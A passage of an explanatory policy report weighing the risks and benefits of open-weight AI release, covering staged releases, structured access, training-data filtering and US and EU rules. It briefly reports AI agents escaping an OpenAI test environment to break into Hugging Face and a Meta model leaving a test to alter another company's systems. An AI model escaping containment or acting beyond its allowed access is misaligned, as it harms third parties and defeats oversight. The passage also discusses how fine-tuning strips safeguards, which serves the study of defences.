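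A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI says its figures can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar advances.

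AISI regards the delay as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The period of greatest danger is then:

exposure = time defenders need − delay before an open-weight model catches up

An organisation that needs six months to repair its systems would be exposed for two months if the delay is four months, and not at all if it is seven. This assumes that the organisation will have access to the best models and start work at once, but many won't.

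In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. This was research, and attributing any added risk to open release would require knowing what the same work costs with a hosted model or a skilled person. The result still casts doubt on the low risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024, because they assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. They also warned against treating all cyber threats as one, and finding a flaw is a different task from attacking through it, so the result calls for a new analysis more than a simple reversal of theirs.

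### What the public gains from open release

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits. A developer could find some marginal risk in a release and still be right to go ahead.

Some safety research requires a model's weights. Researchers can't study how a model works internally through a programming interface, and AISI has its own team that depends on open weights. Others need a model without safety filters, for instance to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech. Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace a model's bias to its source or check whether it was trained on the test questions.

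Open models can lower companies' costs. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Companies can also build on an open model without paying to train one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. The leading models of 2026 cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models do much to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply most specialised chips.

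Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the concentration of power the clearest reason for open release, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). A company that hosts a model controls the model's output for everyone who uses it. A school system, newspaper or small country that has the weights can make those decisions itself. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that government restrictions on open models are currently a greater danger than the models themselves because they would harm innovation and liberty. That is a political judgement that evidence on model capabilities can't settle. Open release also lets hospitals and banks keep their data private by running models themselves, which is a less controversial benefit.

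Open-weight models can also help with defence. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the data company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face had turned to open models because it couldn't get access to closed models that were capable enough.

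Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, claims that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, and he thinks the industry should not openly release dangerous capabilities.

The case supports open release and somewhat weakens the view that closed models are the safe option, since the attack came from a closed developer's agents. But GLM-5.2 was useful mainly because Hugging Face, a legitimate defender, lacked access to a better model. A verification programme that quickly gave defenders access to one might have met the same need. The case also involves a single company with unusual expertise in AI, and most hospitals could not have done what it did.

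The benefits of a release, like its risks, depend on how much it adds to what people can already download. A model that is no better than existing ones adds little risk, but researchers and businesses don't gain much from it either. This weakens Kilcher's defence of GPT-4chan, since researchers could have used GPT-J as easily as trolls could. The hardest decisions are about models that are much better than anything already available, because both the benefits and the risks may be large.

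### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American ones. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia and Microsoft published. PPC Land reports that it had 77 signatories by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which had joined later.

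The letter, on Microsoft's site, begins with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. The signatories argue that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse those too. They accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial measures against them rather than sweeping restrictions on techniques the industry needs.

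The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Programmers can read source code, find the faulty line and correct it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read this way, so publishing them doesn't let the public fix faults in the same way. The argument about closed models is better, as Hugging Face had just discovered, but it doesn't settle whether a given model would do more harm hosted or downloaded.

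Anthropic did not sign, and some observers accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that protectionist bans "would not address my most serious national security concerns" (Quartz, 2026).

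In his post on Anthropic's site, Amodei instead proposes keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers), and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in a report two months later that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

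Each side had commercial reasons to favour the comparison it chose, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong. Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run open-weight models, and Microsoft rents out computers for the same purpose. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with the free ones.

They differ most over how much defenders gain from powerful models. Amodei worries that attackers will have a strong advantage in biology. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development and rollout of Covid-19 vaccines. He says developers should test such questions rigorously before release rather than assume the answers.

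If he is right about biology, the delay between closed and open-weight models offers much less protection there than in cybersecurity. A software company may be able to fix its most serious flaws in four to seven months. A country that needs three years to develop and distribute a vaccine would still be exposed for well over two years after the open-weight model was released.

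## Release routes and safeguards that act before the download

Two safeguards are possible only before a model's weights are public. The developer can hold the finished model back while others look for problems, then widen access in steps, which gives defenders more time. It can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the published file contains less to misuse.

### GPT-2 in 2019

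OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release a language model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a text for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam or abuse, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

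The pauses gave outsiders time to study each version, and OpenAI gave a few research groups early access to larger ones. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one. By this measure, releasing the full model added little to what people could already download. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it couldn't observe what people did with the smaller versions on their own machines.

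OpenAI could have stopped the release at any step, but it couldn't take back the versions it had already published or stop others from training an equivalent. In August two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI held back its largest model for nearly nine months, but the graduates' version was available after about six.

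### GLM-5.3 in 2026

Z.AI staged the release of a far more capable model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company gave the model 869 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, with a two-hour limit on each. GLM-5.3 completed 105, and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, completed 29. Z.AI must have expected some improvement, because Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

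Tse and colleagues, who include three people from Z.AI, report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its programming interface, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.AI also trained or configured the hosted model to reject malicious requests and kept the most sensitive exploit features for the partners.

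Alongside the announcement, Z.AI started a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that the model had found in 269 open-source projects. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, it classed 1,097 of these as medium to high severity. If the projects' maintainers had learned of the flaws only on the day of the announcement, they would have had to fix about 78 of the more serious ones a day to finish before the weights came out. Some may have had earlier warning, but two weeks is still a short time for volunteers to write fixes and for users to install them.

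By 6 September, just over a week after Z.AI released the weights, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. With the weights public, Z.AI could reserve features for vetted partners only on its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

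Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. It is unclear whether the delay made the model safer, because neither the model card nor Tse and colleagues' account reports what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything in response.

### What a developer can learn at each step

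| Step | What it can teach | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | What its own staff can get the model to do | Everything |
| Hosted access for vetted partners | What specialists find, including flaws that defenders can repair | Access, though not what the partners have learned |
| Wider hosted access | How a larger and less careful public uses the model | Access and settings, but not harm already done or answers people have saved |
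| Gated download | How approved users run and adapt the model | Future approvals |
| Open download | Which altered versions people share in public | Almost nothing beyond its own page and later models |

Developers can also offer fine-tuning through hosted access. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer doing this as a step towards open release would usually not want to restrict the fine-tuning data, because the developer wants to see realistic misuse. The developer can then observe what people try to turn the model into before anyone else has the weights.

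Criminals who expect the weights in two weeks have a good reason to wait for them and can avoid the hosted service altogether. A trial of the hosted service that turns up little misuse is therefore little evidence about the people who worry the developer most. The trial is more useful for learning what the model can do, since the partners can look for dangerous abilities without waiting for a criminal to try them.

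A trial reduces harm only if it reveals a problem and the developer acts on it:

expected harm avoided = q × s × a × L

Here q is the chance that the model has a serious problem, s is the chance that the trial reveals it, a is the chance that the developer then changes or cancels the release, and L is the harm this would prevent. Suppose q is 5%, s is 40% and a is 50%. Their product is 1%, so the delay is worthwhile if L is more than 100 times the loss from delaying. L could easily be that large for a model that might help someone attack hospitals, but it wouldn't be for a new word processor.

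Z.AI announced the length of its delay on the first day, so it could not have withheld the weights without breaking a public promise. A developer that chooses its tests before setting a release date has more freedom to act on bad results.

### Structured access

A staged release usually ends with the developer publishing the weights. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane proposed a more lasting arrangement, which he called structured access. The developer lets people use a system within technical and administrative limits, and prevents them from getting round those limits by modifying or copying it. Developers usually do this through hosted access, and can offer some users more than others, for instance by giving approved researchers a version without filters.

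Users remain dependent on the developer, which also decides how much research on the model's internals it will allow.

Casper and colleagues discuss three technical ways to give people part of a model, or a restricted copy, before full release:

* The developer can split the model, so that some of it runs on the user's machine and the rest on a server. This makes the model slower, because the two parts have to keep communicating, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part.
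* It can lock the model to particular secure hardware. Few people have such hardware, and small developers may not be able to afford the system.
* It can publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Existing methods can practically handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while even GPT-J has 6 billion.

None of these is yet a practical way to share a leading model, and Casper and colleagues think the last two might suit only niche uses.

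### The LLaMA leak

Meta used a gated download in February 2023 to release LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers from universities, governments, civil society and industry could apply for the weights. Meta reviewed applications case by case, and the licence prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

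The formula for re-posting also applies to a gate. If each approved person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that none of them does is:

20 people: 0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

2,000 people: 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

Restricting downloads to vetted users can therefore work for a small group but is likely to fail for a large one, even if almost everyone in the group is trustworthy. Vetting lowers the chance that each person leaks the file, but that chance rises if the model is popular, because many outsiders want a copy.

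LLaMA was about as hard a test as gated access could face, with many applicants and an eager public, so its leak doesn't show that all access controls fail. The medical data collections that Oakden-Rayner cited as an example for GPT-4chan to follow also depend on trust, but few people want to pirate hospital records, and a researcher who leaks them risks their career. After a leak, the developer can use its list of approved applicants to investigate, but it can't recover the copies.

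In July 2023 Meta made the weights of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, available to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the information needed to answer it, and a small amount of further training can make that information available again. If the developer removes a subject from the training data, the model never learns it, and anyone who wants to add it has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

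For text models, the developer might remove documents about the features of viruses that would matter to someone building a weapon. For image models, it might remove pornography and child sexual abuse material. The training data contains trillions of fragments of text or billions of images, so most of the sorting has to be automatic.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. Their filter ran a quick check on every document, then examined suspicious ones more closely. It used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but also removed many harmless documents.

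The filtered models did badly on questions about the missing subject but about as well as the unfiltered models on other subjects. They also resisted further training meant to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,500 novels. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training.

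This is the best result so far for a safeguard that stays with a downloaded model, but 10,000 training steps may be a lower barrier than it sounds. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right text might be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that would be. The tested model, with 6.9 billion parameters, is also far smaller than GLM-5.3. Larger models learn more from each document, and it is unclear whether they need stricter filtering.

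Users can also supply the missing information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant textbook or scientific paper. Current models can search the web for such material. Like human novices, models without knowledge of a subject may search less well than those with it, but according to Casper and colleagues, researchers haven't directly tested this in large models.

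Filtering seems to have a lasting effect when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering from the training data, but it has failed for some narrow scientific topics. It does much less to prevent toxic language, which a model can pick up from very little text, so it would have been little use against a model like GPT-4chan. It is also doubtful for a model like GLM-5.3, because it is hard to remove knowledge of hacking without removing what defenders need. Filtering has the most promise in biology, where defenders also need the most time.

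Wallace and colleagues found that the training-data filtering OpenAI had tried for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much they spent on finding it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt works and another doesn't. Tse and colleagues describe a newer approach, in which developers train a model so that certain abilities sit in separate parts, which they can leave out of the published file. Researchers have demonstrated this only in small models.

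Others have tried to make the safeguards they add after training harder to undo. Developers of these methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands of steps or more of training meant to undo them, but Casper and colleagues say that the best have withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. People can undo any safeguard with enough training, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it require much more training.

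### What ten developers report

Casper and colleagues looked at how often developers document such measures. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and read the technical report or model card for each one's most downloaded model as of 15 October.

| Safeguard | Developers that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 |
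| Training the model to resist alteration | 0 |
| Testing altered versions | 1 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Tracing copies | 0 |

IBM described its data filtering in a separate section, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft in a paragraph each, and Alibaba and Google in no more than three sentences. Some of these descriptions cover later training, where removing data is unlikely to have the lasting effect that O'Brien and colleagues found. DeepSeek, LG, Z.AI and the makers of the Llada model mentioned none of the five safeguards. Of six image and video generators that people have used for deepfakes, only two had documents that mentioned removing data for safety.

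The survey measures what developers report, and they may do more. For example, the model card for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 doesn't mention the staged release that Z.AI had announced two weeks earlier. Casper and colleagues also didn't count the separate filters that several developers publish for others to use with their models.

Documentation is still useful because a company choosing a model to build on can't credit a developer for precautions it doesn't know about, and other developers can't copy them. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to do this work, since robust safeguards are expensive to develop and none will be perfect.

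### Green, yellow and red zones

In their 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones to decide which release route suits each.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including from versions that others have maliciously altered | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow public reports of their effects |
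| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the platforms that host the model | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted researchers or approved uses, or offer hosted access while it evaluates a weight release |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a line set for a field such as biology or hacking | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

Tse and colleagues want developers to choose a model's release route by making a single judgement based on its dangerous abilities, who might use them, where people might run the model, and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, a model could be acceptable to release only if laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA.

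They argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A simple example shows why. Suppose a provider's controls stop 80% of the attempts to misuse a hosted model. If the developer publishes the weights and the number of attempts stays the same, five times as many get through:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

To keep the expected harm the same, each successful attempt would have to do a fifth as much damage, so the model would have to be less capable. If the hosted controls stop only 20% of attempts, the factor is 1.25 and the two thresholds can be almost the same. The adjustment therefore depends on how well hosted controls work, which varies a lot. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the thresholds should be, but they allow that developers might raise them over time if users of open models prove good at finding and reporting threats.

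The yellow zone is the most difficult because its measures mostly restrict who can use the model, and these restrictions end when the weights are released. If a model is tolerable only with restricted access in August, something must change before it is safe to publish in September. For example, the flaws it can exploit might be repaired, or new evidence might show that it is less dangerous than the developer feared. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a well-chosen release channel, but they don't explain what changed during the two-week wait.

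If a model turns out to be red after release, they can suggest only actions by others, such as hosting platforms and the makers of products built on it. They also recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of many small increases in risk.

### Costs and unequal access

Early safeguards cost money and time, though data filtering is cheap if it works. For a model that costs $200 million to train, a filter that needs 1% as much computing would cost about $2 million. But a developer may discover only after training that the filter missed something important, and must then accept the flaw or spend another $200 million on retraining. Filters also make more mistakes with some languages and dialects than with others, so the model may work less well for the people whose writing they wrongly remove.

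Staged access is unfair in a different way, because somebody has to choose who gets access first. Z.AI's security partners could look for flaws in their own systems before the public had the weights, but a small hospital that wasn't on the list could not, even though its systems may be harder to repair. Hugging Face had the same problem with closed models when it needed help against OpenAI's escaped agents. The inequality lasts weeks in a staged release but can be permanent under structured access, where the developer or its government decides which countries, companies and researchers qualify.

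*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks. This requirement would prevent some reckless releases, but it would also favour large companies, which can pay for the tests, over universities and small firms, unless regulators limited it to models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues limit their own requirement in this way and recommend simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier.

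### The US review and its exclusion of open weights

The US government considered restricting model weights in 2024 and decided against it. In a July report that President Biden had ordered, NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government collect and assess evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Zhang observes that NTIA and the UK's AISI both recognise restricting weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

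In June 2026 Trump signed an order that called on leading developers to submit new models for government review 30 days before release. The government had 60 days to work out the details, but 1 August passed without a public announcement, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

Three days later, officials told American AI companies at a closed White House meeting that the review would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were also exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In August 2026, then, the public knew about the exemption only from unnamed sources and press reports.

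The Standard suggests that the government wanted to stay competitive with China. At a conference that week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and he warned that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the exclusion of open-weight models short-sighted. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got out of a misconfigured test and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt it from the tests that 1.1 would need. He is right, and the case for testing is stronger than he makes it, because Meta could fix a fault in a hosted model after release but not in downloaded copies.

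Reviewers can test what an open-weight model is able to do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and advise against publishing it if the result is too dangerous. Opponents say that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, but this kind of test doesn't rely on them. MacCarthy instead replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. That is true but only partly answers the objection, because a closed model's provider has a chance of noticing and closing the account.

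### The EU's exemption and the meaning of withdrawal

The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models but exempts some of them from part of its rules. A developer qualifies for the exemption if it publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, together with the weights and information about the model's design and use. An exempt developer doesn't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. IlSoftware.it reports that GLM-5.3's licence provides for Z.AI to carry out a security review of some large companies that sell access to the model, so the licence probably wouldn't qualify.

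The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers of those have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk when the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models that includes:

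training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × fragments of training text

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion fragments. GLM-5.3, which has about 40 billion according to IlSoftware.it, would need about 42 trillion. A model with strong hacking abilities could therefore stay below the threshold because its design is efficient. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities, but someone must first notice those capabilities.

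A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, so the code encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the system back from its users or disabling it. A developer can withdraw an open-weight model by deleting its own files and asking hubs to delete theirs. It can also ask known business users to stop using the model, but a recall order would have no practical effect on someone who downloaded it anonymously.

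People who alter a model can become responsible for it. According to Tse and colleagues, a company counts as the provider of a modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the rough test in the Commission's guidance, a change is significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The test spares thousands of harmless hobbyists from regulation, but someone who makes a dangerous version with little computing may also escape these duties.

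### Releases in other countries

One objection to any national rule is that a developer elsewhere can publish an equivalent model. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun control, and that governments successfully ban many things criminals want. The comparison is limited because weights, unlike guns, can be copied for free. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, is still very common even though it is illegal almost everywhere.

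His practical point is better. Most people get models from a hub and run large ones on rented computers, and US law can reach many of the companies that provide both. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it needs about 446 GB of memory, including the usual 20% allowance for overhead. Running it takes four of NVIDIA's H200 processors, which cost about $128,000 at the early 2025 price. A ban enforced through hubs and cloud companies would keep most amateurs from running the model. It would not stop a well-funded criminal group from buying the processors, and it would do very little about models small enough for a laptop.

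Rules can also influence foreign developers before they release a model. MacCarthy suggests requiring companies that sell to American customers to follow US safety procedures, and using the US-China talks to agree on controls for narrow dangers such as biological weapons. The sales requirement could affect companies like Moonshot, which charge for hosted access and for some commercial uses of their weights. It would have less influence on a developer that gives its model away and expects no revenue from the American market.

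Zhang notes that competition between companies and countries discourages any one developer from holding back. Z.AI nevertheless delayed GLM-5.3 while competing with Moonshot and DeepSeek at home and with closed American models abroad. The delay lasted only two weeks, so it doesn't show whether the company would wait several months and risk losing customers.
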